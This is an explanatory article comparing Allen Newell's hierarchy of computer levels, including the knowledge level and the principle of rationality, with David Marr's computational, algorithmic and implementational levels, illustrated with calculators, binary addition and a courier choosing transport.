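# Newell's knowledge, symbol and physical levels, and how they compare with Marr's levels of analysis

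## Two ways of dividing a thinking system into levels

A level of description is a way of describing a whole machine or animal in one vocabulary, without the details that belong to other vocabularies. Around 1980, the American computer scientist Allen Newell and the English neuroscientist David Marr each proposed a set of such levels for systems that think or perceive. Newell's top level describes a system by its knowledge and goals, while Marr's describes it by the problem it solves. Philosophers and AI researchers have compared the two schemes ever since.

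### The pocket calculator

Someone types 37 + 25 into a pocket calculator and the display shows 62. One explanation is that 62 is the sum of the two numbers, so anyone who can add could have predicted the display without opening the case. Another is that the calculator's program adds 7 and 5 to get 12, keeps the 2, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6. A third is that pressing a key closes a contact in the circuit, voltages change, transistors switch, and segments of the display darken.

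All of these explanations are true of the same event, and which one is useful depends on what a person wants to know. Someone checking a restaurant bill needs only the arithmetic. An engineer who wonders why longer numbers take more steps needs the program. Neither explains why a calculator with a flat battery doesn't work. The explanations can also vary somewhat independently. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) writes that computer engineers can either convert the decimal numbers to binary, add them and convert the answer back, or build less efficient circuits that work in decimal throughout. The display shows 62 with either method. General-purpose computers mostly use binary, and pocket calculators mostly use decimal.

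An algorithm is a procedure in definite steps, such as adding column by column from the right and carrying. A program is one or more algorithms written in a form that a machine can run. A data structure is an arrangement in which the machine holds the information a program works on, such as a list of prices. Smith (1978), in *How Is a Knowledge Representation System Like a Piano?*, defined a symbol as something that stands for something else. The numeral 37 stands for a number, and so do the Roman XXXVII and the binary 100101. As Marr pointed out, the choice of notation affects what is easy to do with a number. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, binary does the reverse, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult.

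### Newell's address to the AI association

Newell (1927–1992) came to these questions as a builder of programs. He studied physics at Stanford and spent a year studying graduate mathematics at Princeton before joining the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, where he met the social scientist Herbert Simon in 1952 (Laird and Rosenbloom, *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992). With Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, he wrote the Logic Theorist, one of the first working AI programs, which proved a theorem from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in August 1956. Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, and Newell became the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1980.

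Newell gave his presidential address at Stanford on 19 August 1980. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) identifies the event as the First National Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Citations of the address carry different dates because Carnegie-Mellon, his university, issued the text as a report in July 1981, *AI Magazine* printed it that summer, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 1982.

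Newell (1980) observed in *The Knowledge Level* that AI researchers used "representation" almost as a technical term. It meant data structures together with the processes that read, write and otherwise use them, because a list of prices represents prices only if some program treats it that way. "Knowledge" had no comparable definition, although people spoke freely of knowledge engineering and knowledge sources. It seemed to mean whatever a representation has. Newell wanted to know what a system has when it has knowledge, and he offered three signs that the field was confused about this.

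One was the almost magical role that his colleagues gave to representation, which he illustrated with a puzzle about a mutilated chessboard. An ordinary board has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover it easily. Cutting off two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62 squares, the right area for 31 dominoes, and the puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover them. A program that tries one layout after another faces an enormous search, and it can't prove that no covering exists until it has ruled out every possibility. Counting the colours settles the question quickly. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one white, and 31 dominoes must cover 31 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the mutilated board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it.

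Both approaches deal with the same board but represent it differently, the search as a huge set of layouts and the count as a pair of totals. Newell reported that, as of 1980, nobody had found a reasonable way to state "find the good representation" as a problem that a program could work on, and many people inferred that inventing representations must take a new kind of intelligence. He granted that this view had some merit, but he worried that people were treating representation as a homunculus, a little man inside the machine who does the real thinking. Saying that a program succeeds because it has the right representation doesn't explain what the representation gives it.

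Newell's next sign was a dispute about logic. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a method for proving theorems by computer. It uses a single rule and works on statements in first-order logic, a notation for claims about all or some things of a kind. From "the switch is off or the lamp is lit" and "the lamp is not lit or the room is bright", the rule derives "the switch is off or the room is bright". To prove a theorem, the program assumes that the theorem is false and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. Researchers hoped that they had found a general-purpose method of reasoning. According to Newell, it was clear within about five years that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard or handle tasks such as planning a robot's actions.

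The reaction, whose slogan was "uniform procedures will not work", did some good. It led to new programming languages for AI, such as Planner and Conniver, that had goals and search built in. But it also left a vaguer belief that logic itself is bad for AI, which was strong enough that Patrick Hayes wrote *In Defence of Logic* in 1977. The dispute continued after the address. Newell (1982) included a table of the field's controversies in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, which dated the split between theorem-proving and problem-solving from 1965 and gave no end date.

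The chessboard puzzle helps show what was wrong with the inference. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote the puzzle out in first-order logic in 1964 as a challenge to theorem provers, and later work established that resolution needs exponentially many steps to solve it in that form. So the critics were right about the procedure. But the colour count is also a logical argument, and there is a short resolution proof once someone adds suitable extra variables to the formulation. The difficulty came from applying a particular method to a particular formulation. People who drew a conclusion about logic in general had failed to distinguish between a notation, the procedure that works on it, and the knowledge it expresses.

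The last sign was a questionnaire from Ronald Brachman, of the research firm BBN, and Brian Cantwell Smith, of MIT. In 1978 they decided to edit a special issue on knowledge representation for the newsletter of SIGART, a professional group for AI researchers. They had no clear picture of the field, so they wrote to the people working in it. The questionnaire grew so long that Smith estimated it might take an hour or two just to read. It covered technical details, such as how a system handles "all" and "some", as well as fundamentals. One question distinguished seven things: the data structures in a computer, the program that manipulates them, the resulting behaviour, the world, a person's thinking about the world, the language the person uses, and the abstract thing called knowledge about the world. It asked which two of these representation holds between.

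About 80 replies came back, many on behalf of whole projects and typically ten single-spaced pages long. They agreed on nothing of substance. Brachman and Smith's *Special issue on knowledge representation* (1980) presented the result as evidence of an astounding variety of opinion. Newell could find no underlying pattern in it either, and quoted a respondent who wrote that "standard practice in the representation of knowledge is the scandal of AI".

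This evidence is weaker than it looks. Smith had warned in advance that if the survey found no coherence, the editors could conclude only that they had failed to find it, because no survey can establish that a discipline has no structure. Newell himself thought the questions imprecise. But his argument did not depend on proving that the field was in chaos. He said he saw no crisis, much less a scandal, since periods of diversity are not a problem for a science. He also conceded that the signs he cited were mostly about representation and logic and had little to do with knowledge. He treated knowledge as one way into a tangle of notions that he expected to become clear together, and did not argue that it had to come first.

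Newell told his audience that the answer was already present in how AI researchers worked, and that they might well feel they had thought of knowledge this way all along. His job was to state the idea openly and make it a scientific claim.

### Marr and the limits of recording neurons

Marr trained as a mathematician and began by studying the brain. His early work included a 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. According to the theory, each of the cerebellum's 15 million Purkinje cells can learn more than 200 patterns. Marr found the theory disappointing even if it was true, because it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a large, simple memory at some point, but did not explain why or what the memory should contain.

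Marr came to think that the study of vision had the same problem. In the 1950s the physiologist Horace Barlow had recorded from single cells in the frog's retina and found some that respond strongly to a small dark disc moving to and fro. An intact frog shown such a disc turns and snaps at it, so these cells looked like "bug detectors". By 1972 Barlow was arguing that a description of what single nerve cells do and how they influence one another would be enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Marr had shared the excitement, but he objected that such recordings describe cells without explaining what they are for. Suppose someone found a "grandmother cell", which fires only when its owner sees her grandmother. The discovery would show that the cell exists, but not why it exists or how a brain could build it from the cells already known. Marr argued that anyone who had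 those answers could program them on a computer, and the discovery of cells that respond to hands had not enabled anybody to program a hand detector.

Marr compared studying neurons alone to trying "to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". The structure of feathers makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He did not dismiss recordings from neurons, but he thought researchers also needed to analyze the task, by working out what information a seeing creature has to extract from an image and why this is possible.

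Marr moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s because he thought the best way to discover what is hard about seeing was to try to make a machine do it. But he complained that AI researchers had too often mistaken a program that performs a task for a theory of the task. They had also mistaken particular data structures, such as the property lists of the programming language Lisp, for theories of how to represent knowledge. This complaint resembles Newell's worry about the magic of representation. Both men thought their colleagues were describing a mechanism without explaining what it achieves.

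Marr worked out his levels with the physicist Tomaso Poggio. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, which they wrote together, gives an early version with four levels, one for the computation, one for the algorithm and two for the machinery. Poggio later recalled that their long discussions in the spring of 1976 began from a division into cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the organism. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The change matters because analysing the problem a fly solves can explain why the fly behaves as it does, while a list of its behaviours only describes them.

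Marr did not live to see the scheme's influence. He had leukaemia, and according to The New York Review of Books the illness forced him to write *Vision* a few years earlier than he had planned. He died in Boston on 17 November 1980 (Poggio, 1981, *Marr's Approach to Vision*), three months after Newell's address, and the book came out in 1982.

### The two schemes

Newell began with the levels that computer engineers already used, which run from electronic devices up to the symbol level, where the system is described in terms of programs and data structures. He added the knowledge level directly above the symbol level. At the knowledge level, an observer treats the system as an agent with knowledge, goals and possible actions, and predicts that it will choose actions that it knows will lead to its goals.

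Marr argued that a full explanation of any machine that processes information must cover three levels. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementational level covers how physical parts realise them.

Newell and Marr had different purposes. Newell wanted to find the place of knowledge in a computer. He held that his levels exist in nature and are more than points of view, so his proposal was a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. Marr was describing what a complete explanation of a capacity such as vision must contain. The calculator fits easily into Marr's scheme, and his own worked example was a similar device, the cash register. The calculator's place in Newell's scheme is less obvious. It has circuits and a program, but it is hard to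 say what its goals would be. Newell tied knowledge to rationality, the use of knowledge to pursue goals, and he thought it unclear in what sense a system without rationality could have knowledge at all.

Later discussions often give Newell three levels (knowledge, symbol and physical), which can hide this difference. His own list has no single "physical level". The phrase is shorthand for several hardware levels that he described separately: devices, circuits, logic and register transfer (the movement of groups of bits between small stores). This shorthand is partly why Newell seems to have the same number of levels as Marr.

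## Newell's levels of a computer, from devices to symbols

Newell had worked with most of these levels for a decade before he gave the address. In 1971 he and the engineer Gordon Bell published *Computer Structures*, a textbook with detailed descriptions of many machines, and proposed a set of levels for understanding and designing them. By their definition, which Bell (1978) quotes in *Seven Views of Computer Systems*, each level has its own language for describing the components of a system, the ways of combining them, and the laws that determine how the combination behaves. In the address, Newell added the medium, which is whatever the components process.

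Bell and Newell's model case was the electric circuit. Its components include resistors, capacitors and voltage sources, which an engineer connects by wiring their terminals together. The medium is current and voltage. Ohm's law relates the two in a resistor, and Kirchhoff's laws govern how they add up in a network. With these laws, the engineer can calculate a circuit's behavior from its components and wiring.

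### The levels from bottom to top

Newell's own table gives these details only for the register-transfer and symbol levels. The other rows below draw on his text, on the section *Abstraction and Notation* in a later edition of the textbook, and on *Computer Engineering*, which starts one level lower, with the materials of the devices.

| Level | Medium | Components | Rules of composition | Laws of behaviour |
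|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Electrons, magnetic domains | Pieces of semiconductor, insulator and metal | Forming the materials into devices | Semiconductor physics, electromagnetism |
| Circuit | Current and voltage | Resistors, capacitors, transistors | Wires between terminals | Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws |
| Logic: logic circuits | Single bits | Gates (AND, OR, NOT), memory elements | Connections between terminals | Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false |
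| Logic: register transfer | Groups of bits | Registers, functional units such as adders | Transfer paths | Logical operations |
| Symbol | Symbols and expressions | Memories and operations | Designation and association | Interpretation, one step after another |
| Configuration | Amounts of data | Processors, memories, links | Connections between units | Capacities and flow rates, but no full set of laws |

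At the device and circuit levels, quantities vary continuously. From the logic level up they are discrete, and a bit has only two possible values. The logic level distinguishes digital machines from other electrical systems such as radios, which can also be described at the circuit level. In the simplest logic circuits, the output depends only on the present inputs. Other logic circuits contain elements that store a value, so the equations that describe them must include time.

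A typical statement at the register-transfer level is A ← B + C, which means the machine adds the contents of registers B and C (two small stores) and puts the sum in register A. Many transfers can happen at once, whereas an ordinary program runs one step at a time.

Newell drew the configuration level to one side because it lies directly above both the symbol level and the register-transfer level. It describes a computer by its large units and how much data each can hold or move. Barbacci, Bell and Siewiorek distinguish seven types of unit, including memories, which hold information without changing it, and links, which carry it from place to place. Bell and Newell compared this description to a chemical engineer's view of an oil refinery. The configuration level is useful for deciding whether a disk is fast enough, but it leaves out what the programs do.

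### Adding 5 and 3

Suppose a program has stored 5 under the name `a` and 3 under the name `b`, and reaches the line `total = a + b`. At the symbol level, `a` and `b` stand for the stored numbers, `+` stands for a process the machine can carry out, and `total` stands for the place where the result goes. This description is enough to explain why `total` becomes 8.

Before the line can run, another program translates it into machine instructions, including one to add. A University of Washington course handout, *Register-transfer-level description*, lists what a simple processor does with such an instruction. One register, the program counter, holds the instruction's address. The processor sends this address to memory, loads the returned instruction into another register, and adds 1 to the program counter so that it holds the next instruction's address. It then decodes the instruction, sends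 the contents of two registers to the adder, and stores the adder's output in a third. With four-bit registers, the inputs are 0101 and 0011 and the output is 1000.

The adder is a set of gates, one group for each column. Each group receives a bit from each number and a carry from the column to its right. It produces a 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and it passes on a carry if at least two of them are. In the rightmost column, 1 and 1 give 0 and a carry. The second column has 0, 1 and the carry, and the third has 1, 0 and the carry, so each also gives 0 and a carry. The leftmost column has only the carry, so it produces 1.

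At the circuit level, the bits are voltages. In a machine that runs on five volts, a wire near zero volts might count as 0 and a wire near five volts as 1. A voltage takes time to change, and the carry takes time to move from column to column. If a simple adder starts with no carries, its output wires pass through 0110, 0100 and 0000 before they settle at 1000. The machine has to wait for the wires to settle before it stores the result. The statement A ← B + C includes none of these intermediate values.

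The voltages don't determine which number the machine has computed, either. The pattern 1000 can stand for 8 or, in the usual notation for numbers that can be negative, for −8. Which one it stands for depends on how the rest of the program uses it.

*Structural Levels of the PDP-8*, by Bell, Newell and Siewiorek, describes a real minicomputer in this way, from its configuration down to its electronic circuits.

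### Two definitions for every level

Newell defines each level in two ways. The first uses only the level's own terms, so a programmer can learn what `+` does without knowing anything about gates, and a gate designer can work without knowing much about electricity. The second is a reduction, which translates every part of the level into systems at the level below. A bit becomes a range of voltages, an AND gate becomes an arrangement of transistors, and a register becomes a row of memory elements.

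Newell regarded neither definition as more fundamental, but he insisted that both must exist and match. In binary arithmetic, 0101 plus 0011 is 1000, so the gates must also produce 1000. If the machine stored the adder's output too early and got 0110, the two definitions would not match, and an engineer would call the machine faulty.

Many different systems can implement the same level. Most computers use electrical circuits, but Newell mentioned that some circuits work with fluids. The choice of basic parts is also partly a convention. *Levels and Abstractions* points out that a designer can start from AND and NOT gates or build everything from NAND gates, which give 0 only when all their inputs are 1. Not every layer of organisation counts as a new level. Programmers build large routines out of smaller ones and write new programming languages in old ones, but these all consist of symbols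 and operations on them.

Newell calls the link between the register-transfer and symbol levels the architecture. It is the register-transfer system that creates a machine language and runs it as the programmer's manual describes. Bell used the word differently, for the machine as a programmer sees it, apart from the organisation of the data flow and the design of the logic. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, describe architecture in Newell's sense as the fixed structure of a programmable machine. The processor always repeats the same cycle of fetching an instruction and carrying it out, but the program in memory can change, so the same processor can keep an inventory or play a game.

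### What ordinary levels have in common

Newell thought that all these levels share four features, which he described as transparently obvious:

- **Determinate behaviour.** A full description of a system at one level, together with its starting state and inputs, fixes what the system will do. Anyone who knows the gates and the two numbers can work out the sum.
- **Local processing.** The behaviour of the whole comes from components that each work on what reaches them. No gate in the adder has access to the numbers 5 and 3. Each one receives a few bits and produces another.
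- **Variety through structure.** A few types of component can produce an immense range of behaviour, because there are so many ways to put them together. The same gates can make an adder, a clock or a complete processor.
- **A passive medium.** The medium consists of states of matter that stay as they are until a component changes them. A stored 0101 does nothing by itself.

He spelled them out because the knowledge level departs from them, in ways that he expected to surprise his audience.

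### Why Newell thought the levels were real

In 1971 Bell and Newell wrote that each level arises by abstraction from the levels below it, and that the levels exist in how an analyst describes a machine. By 1980 Newell had come to think that the levels exist in nature, and he gave two reasons for treating them as more than abstractions.

The first is that an ordinary abstraction applies to everything of a kind. Any physical object has a mass, so a physicist can always consider its mass and ignore its colour. But not every electronic circuit has a logic-level description. The voltage in a radio's amplifier follows the signal smoothly, and dividing its range into 0 and 1 would produce a string of bits that obeys no useful law. Only special circuits behave as logic, and only special logic systems run programs. Each level therefore describes a narrower class of machines than the level below it,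 and whether a physical machine belongs to that class is a question of fact.

Newell's other reason concerns technology, by which he meant a routine way to build a physical system from a specification, within limits of time and cost. Given a diagram of gates, a manufacturer can produce a matching chip without inventing anything. Newell argued that people can't create a new level between two existing ones just by thinking of it, because "Nature has a say in whether a technology can exist".

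The argument about special circuits is the stronger of the two. An analyst may choose the vocabulary of 0 and 1, but the circuit determines whether that vocabulary predicts anything. The technology test is less clear because what counts as routine depends on physics and on the state of engineering, which changes over time. Newell said that the notion of a technology had not received the attention it deserved.

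The tests also didn't settle which levels belong on the list, even for Bell and Newell, who had drawn it up together. By 1978 Bell had dropped the program level. He objected that it concerns a computer's function, while the other levels concern its structure. He also noted that in some machines small built-in programs carry out each instruction, so there is a second program level down among the registers. Newell kept the program level, and the knowledge level sits directly on top of it. Bell's objection doesn't show that the levels are unreal.

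Newell also stressed that every level is an approximation. If a voltage spike turns the leftmost bit of 1000, the binary sum of 5 and 3, into a 0, the program will output 0, and the error can't be explained from the program alone. Engineers try to prevent such failures with design rules, for example by limiting how many gates one gate can feed. When a design comes close to too many of these limits, building it is no longer routine and requires invention. The levels at the two ends of the list are also incomplete. Computer engineers use the device level only to make components for circuits, and Newell conceded that the configuration level is closer to a pure abstraction than to a true level.

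The levels also do not describe a computer's surroundings. In Newell's example of a computer on board an aeroplane, only the computer has a register-transfer description. The designer needs to know only which signals arrive from outside, and can describe them as voltages, bits or symbols, depending on the level.

### Symbols and the physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell based the symbol level on an idea that he and Simon had presented when they received the Turing Award. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, define a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols and processes that work on them. Symbols are physical patterns that combine into larger structures called expressions. The processes create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, so the machine's collection of expressions changes over time.

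Two further definitions connect the patterns to something outside themselves:

- **Designation.** An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. In the example above, `total` designates a place in memory, because the machine can use the name to change what is stored there.
- **Interpretation.** A system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. The machine interprets `a + b` when it adds the two numbers.

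Newell and Simon added several requirements. A symbol can designate any expression. Every process the machine can carry out has an expression that designates it. The machine can create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions last until something changes or deletes them, and the machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of them. General-purpose computers come close to meeting these conditions. A basic pocket calculator doesn't, because its user can't give it a new procedure to store and carry out.

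The idea developed in stages, according to a passage from Newell and Simon that Augusto quotes. Logicians had learned to treat symbols as tokens that people manipulate by strict rules, without regard to meaning. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could follow such rules by reading and writing marks on a tape. Augusto shows how it can add 2 and 3. The tape holds two 1s, a blank and three 1s, and the machine fills the blank with a 1 and erases the last 1, which leaves five 1s. Later computers stored their programs in the same memory as their data, so they could treat an expression as an instruction. The last stage was list processing, a style of programming in which one symbol gives access to a structure stored elsewhere. It brought back the idea that symbols stand for things, which the logicians had set aside.

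The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as human action, which suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

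The claim of necessity is riskier, because a single intelligent system that is not a physical symbol system would refute it. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which remains valuable even though many diseases have other causes, but their definition of "necessary" allows no such exceptions. The claim of sufficiency is much harder to refute, because if a program fails to show intelligence, a defender can always reply that nobody has yet found the right way to organise it.

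Newell and Simon's hypothesis also goes further than the familiar point that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation someone can specify, because it proposes what kind of machine an intelligent one is. Newell developed the idea in *Physical symbol systems* (1980), which he had delivered in 1979 at the first meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, according to UCSD's *Reading guide*. He acknowledged there that he had defined "symbol" within his own theory, and wrote that it was a further hypothesis that this definition covers the symbols people use every day.

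### Time scales in human thought

If people are symbol systems, something in the brain must do what registers and adders do in a computer. Newell and colleagues assigned this role to neural circuits, networks of cells that excite and inhibit one another. These circuits work in parallel on continuous signals, so the list of human levels has no obvious counterpart to the level of gates and bits. The technology test is also hard to apply, since nobody can manufacture a brain from a specification.

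In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell arranged human activity by how long it takes. Anderson (2002), in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude*, reproduces the scheme. It has four bands, and each covers activity roughly a thousand times slower than the one before:

| Band | Time scale | Typical activity |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.1 to 10 milliseconds | Parts of cells, neurons, neural circuits |
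| Cognitive | 0.1 to 10 seconds | Deliberate acts, simple operations, unit tasks |
| Rational | Minutes to hours | Longer tasks |
| Social | Days to months | Activity such as taking a course |

A deliberate act might be pressing a key or looking at part of a screen. A unit task is a small job that people treat as a single piece of work, such as inserting a line while editing a page.

The time scales limit what a theory of the mind can propose. If a neural circuit needs about ten milliseconds and a deliberate act takes about a hundred, the act has room for only about ten circuit steps in a row. In Newell's view, these limits loosen over longer time scales. According to a Bowdoin College course guide to *Unified Theories of Cognition*, one reader may therefore conclude that psychologists should study the brain because it constrains their theories so tightly, and another that they can ignore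 it because the constraints hardly affect the most interesting kinds of thinking.

Newell wanted a single theory to cover perception, thought and action. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, a summary of his book, Newell (1992) offered the program Soar as an example of such a theory and said that it should not be the only candidate. He thought that a theory of the architecture, the mind's machinery, applied best to the cognitive band. Given more time, a person can bring more knowledge to a problem, and the outcome depends less on the architecture. But the architecture's effects never disappear entirely, and Newell and colleagues saw them in slips of the tongue, memory errors and perceptual illusions.

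Anderson tested how much small-scale details matter over long periods, using computer tutors that taught mathematics and programming. The tutors followed students' work in steps of about ten seconds, and students learned more slowly when the same feedback covered larger stretches of work. So events at the top of the cognitive band affect what people learn over a hundred-hour course. Anderson found much weaker evidence that events lasting tens of milliseconds affect education, which is consistent with Newell's view that the finest details of the machinery matter little over long periods.

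## How goals and knowledge predict action

The levels described so far explain a machine by its parts or its program. People usually predict one another without knowing about either. A woman waiting in a restaurant expects her friend to come because the friend knows where it is and promised to be there, so she is puzzled when the friend doesn't arrive. Someone with a broken-down car trusts a neighbour to fix it because the neighbour knows about cars. Newell used examples like these to introduce the knowledge level.

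Newell's knowledge level hypothesis is that the knowledge level is a true systems level, directly above the symbol level. Its medium is knowledge, and its law of behaviour is the principle of rationality.

### The parts of an agent

At the knowledge level, the system is an agent with a body, a body of knowledge and a set of goals.

The body is whatever the agent uses to act on its surroundings. Newell treats it as a set of actions for simplicity, but it can be any physical system. A robot's arm may be very complicated, for example, but the knowledge-level description includes only the agent's ability to set it in motion.

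The body of knowledge is everything the agent knows. The agent keeps what it knows, and its actions can add more. Newell preferred not to call this a memory, because a memory has a capacity, a way of encoding its contents and a way of finding them again, and the body of knowledge has none of these. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) explain in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* that an agent can therefore use any knowledge it acquires for every future goal, and that there is no limit on how much knowledge it can have or use in making a choice.

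A goal is also knowledge of a state of affairs, such as a parcel being at a customer's door. Newell separated goals from the agent's other knowledge only because the agent tries to bring them about. A courier, for example, knows what a missed delivery is without wanting one. If she wants one thing only as a means to another, that relation is part of her knowledge and adds no structure to the agent.

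### The principle of rationality

According to the principle, if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. "Select" has a technical meaning here. Selecting an action makes it a candidate, and the agent may still do something else. Newell calls the group of candidates the selected set. For a goal G, it is

S(G) = {every action that the agent knows will lead to G}

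If only one action remains after an observer has applied all the relevant principles, the observer can predict that action. If several remain, the observer can predict only that the agent will do one of them.

Newell added two auxiliary principles. Under the equipotence of acceptable actions, two actions that lead to the same goal both belong in the selected set, and neither counts as better. Under the preference for joint goal satisfaction, an agent with two goals looks for an action that achieves both. The effective set is then the intersection of the two selected sets, S(G₁) ∩ S(G₂).

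Suppose a courier has 50 minutes to deliver a parcel and an allowance of 10 euros for the trip. She could pay more out of her own pocket, but she wants to stay within the allowance. She knows the following times and fares:

| Option | Time | Fare | On time? | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 20 minutes | 18 euros | Yes | No |
| Tram | 35 minutes | 3 euros | Yes | Yes |
| Walk | 70 minutes | Free | No | Yes |

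The selected sets are

S(on time) = {taxi, tram}

S(within budget) = {tram, walk}

S(on time) ∩ S(within budget) = {tram}

An observer who knows her goals and the timetable can therefore predict that she will take the tram, without knowing how she makes decisions. The taxi would arrive 15 minutes sooner, but that gives her no reason to take it, because the tram is fast enough to achieve the goal.

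If there were also a bus that took 45 minutes and cost 3 euros, the intersection would contain both the tram and the bus. Newell thought that general goals, such as saving effort, settle many cases like this. If the bus stops outside the customer's door and the courier dislikes carrying parcels, she will take the bus.

The selected sets depend on what the courier knows. If she has never heard of the tram, neither set includes it. If a strike has stopped the trams and she hasn't heard about it, both sets still include the tram, and an observer should expect her to set off for the tram stop. As Newell put it, physical limits restrict what an agent can do but affect what it selects only if it knows about them.

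The same reasoning works for a series of actions. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) applies it to a monkey in a room with a chair and some bananas that hang out of reach. The observer assumes that the monkey wants to eat bananas, that it can push the chair, climb on it and grasp things, and that it knows all this and knows it could reach the bananas from the chair. The observer then infers that the monkey knows the whole plan would work, so the plan belongs in the selected set. Dietterich stresses that this is a weak conclusion, because there may be other ways to get the bananas and the plan is only one of the things the monkey might do. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumptions. A monkey that dislikes bananas might leave them alone, or it might fetch them for a friend.

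### Conflict, uncertainty and other agents

If the tram and the bus are no longer available, only the taxi gets the courier there on time and only walking keeps her within budget, so no option meets both goals. She will presumably do something, but the principle no longer predicts what.

Sometimes a further goal settles the conflict. Perhaps the courier cares about time and money only because she wants to keep her job, and she knows that her employer dismisses people for lateness but not for overspending. Then the taxi is the only option that serves that goal. If the two goals serve no common goal, Newell allowed the observer to add a preference, which ranks one state of affairs above another. A courier who would rather lose 8 euros than be late will take the taxi.

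Uncertainty causes a different problem, because the principle applies only when the agent knows that an action will lead to a goal. Suppose the tram is running again but is on time only nine days out of ten, while the taxi is always on time. The courier now pays her own fares and earns 30 euros if she is on time and nothing if she is late. One possible extension of the principle is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average result weighted by probability. The tram has an expected value of 0.9 × 30 − 3 = 24 euros, the taxi 30 − 18 = 12 euros, and walking 0, so she should take the tram. Newell also mentions the rule of minimising the largest possible loss. If the tram is late, she loses 3 euros, whereas the taxi always leaves her 12 euros better off, so this rule favours the taxi. Both rules are reasonable, and an observer has to know which one she follows to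 predict her choice.

Game theory covers cases in which the result also depends on what other agents do. For example, two couriers might each have to choose between a main road and a back road, where each road is quick only if one courier uses it. Each courier should take the road the other doesn't. Even if they know everything about the roads and each other's goals, they may still have no reason to expect one arrangement over the other.

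Newell acknowledged that game theorists, economists and decision theorists had already explored these extensions. He described a few to show where the search for a complete principle leads, then wrote, "No such principle exists." In the real world, an agent's knowledge may not determine which actions lead to which goals. More knowledge may not help, because there may be no state of knowledge that would determine the action.

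An economist could reply that a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, always determines an action except when there is a tie. In a footnote, Newell answered that such systems give the agent a complete set of preferences that already specifies every choice. He argued that they no longer connect actions to goals through knowledge of the world, and so the move "actually abandons the enterprise". This criticism is fair to a list that just records what the courier would choose in each situation, but less fair to expected value, which still depends on what she knows. If she learned that the tram was on time only four days in ten, the tram's expected value would fall to 9 euros and she would switch to the taxi. A better reason to accept Newell's conclusion is that a real agent may not have a complete and consistent set of preferences.

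### The princess and the two doors

Newell illustrated the problem with Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king discovers that his daughter has a lover and puts the man on trial in an arena, where he must open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a lady he will marry. The night before the trial, the princess finds out what is behind each door and learns that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. At the trial she signals to her lover, who goes straight to the door she indicates. Stockton ends the story by asking the reader whether the lady or the tiger was behind it.

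The princess knows everything she needs to about the doors. Her goal of keeping her lover alive gives a selected set containing only the lady's door, while her goal of keeping him from her rival gives one containing only the tiger's. The two sets have no door in common, and learning more about the doors would not change that. Newell concluded that the dilemma is the princess's own and not a fault in the scientist's model of her. She did make a choice, but it may not be possible to describe at the knowledge level how she made it.

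Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level – A Philosophical Enrichment for the Next Twenty Years*, thinks Newell gave up too early on predicting the princess's choice. An observer who knows she is generous would expect her to save her lover, and one who knows she is jealous would expect her to send him to the tiger. Basden considers such expectations more useful than anything the observer could learn by studying her mental processes. These expectations show that an observer can often predict more than Newell's example suggests. But generosity and jealousy work here as preferences, which the extended principle already includes. Newell's point still holds for a princess who has no settled preference until the moment she chooses.

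### Three differences from the levels below

The knowledge level differs from the ordinary levels in all four features they share. The difference in medium depends on what knowledge is, and the other three differences follow from the agent and the principle of rationality.

The agent has no significant internal structure. Engineers make different machines by rearranging components, but every agent has the same kinds of parts, and there are no rules for building complicated agents out of simple ones. Two couriers behave differently because one of them knows about the tram. Newell defined the agent this way so that an observer would not need to know its internal structure. Basden objects that the contrast is not so sharp, because the values stored in an ordinary machine also affect its behaviour. That is true, but predicting what the machine will do with those values still requires knowing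 its wiring or program.

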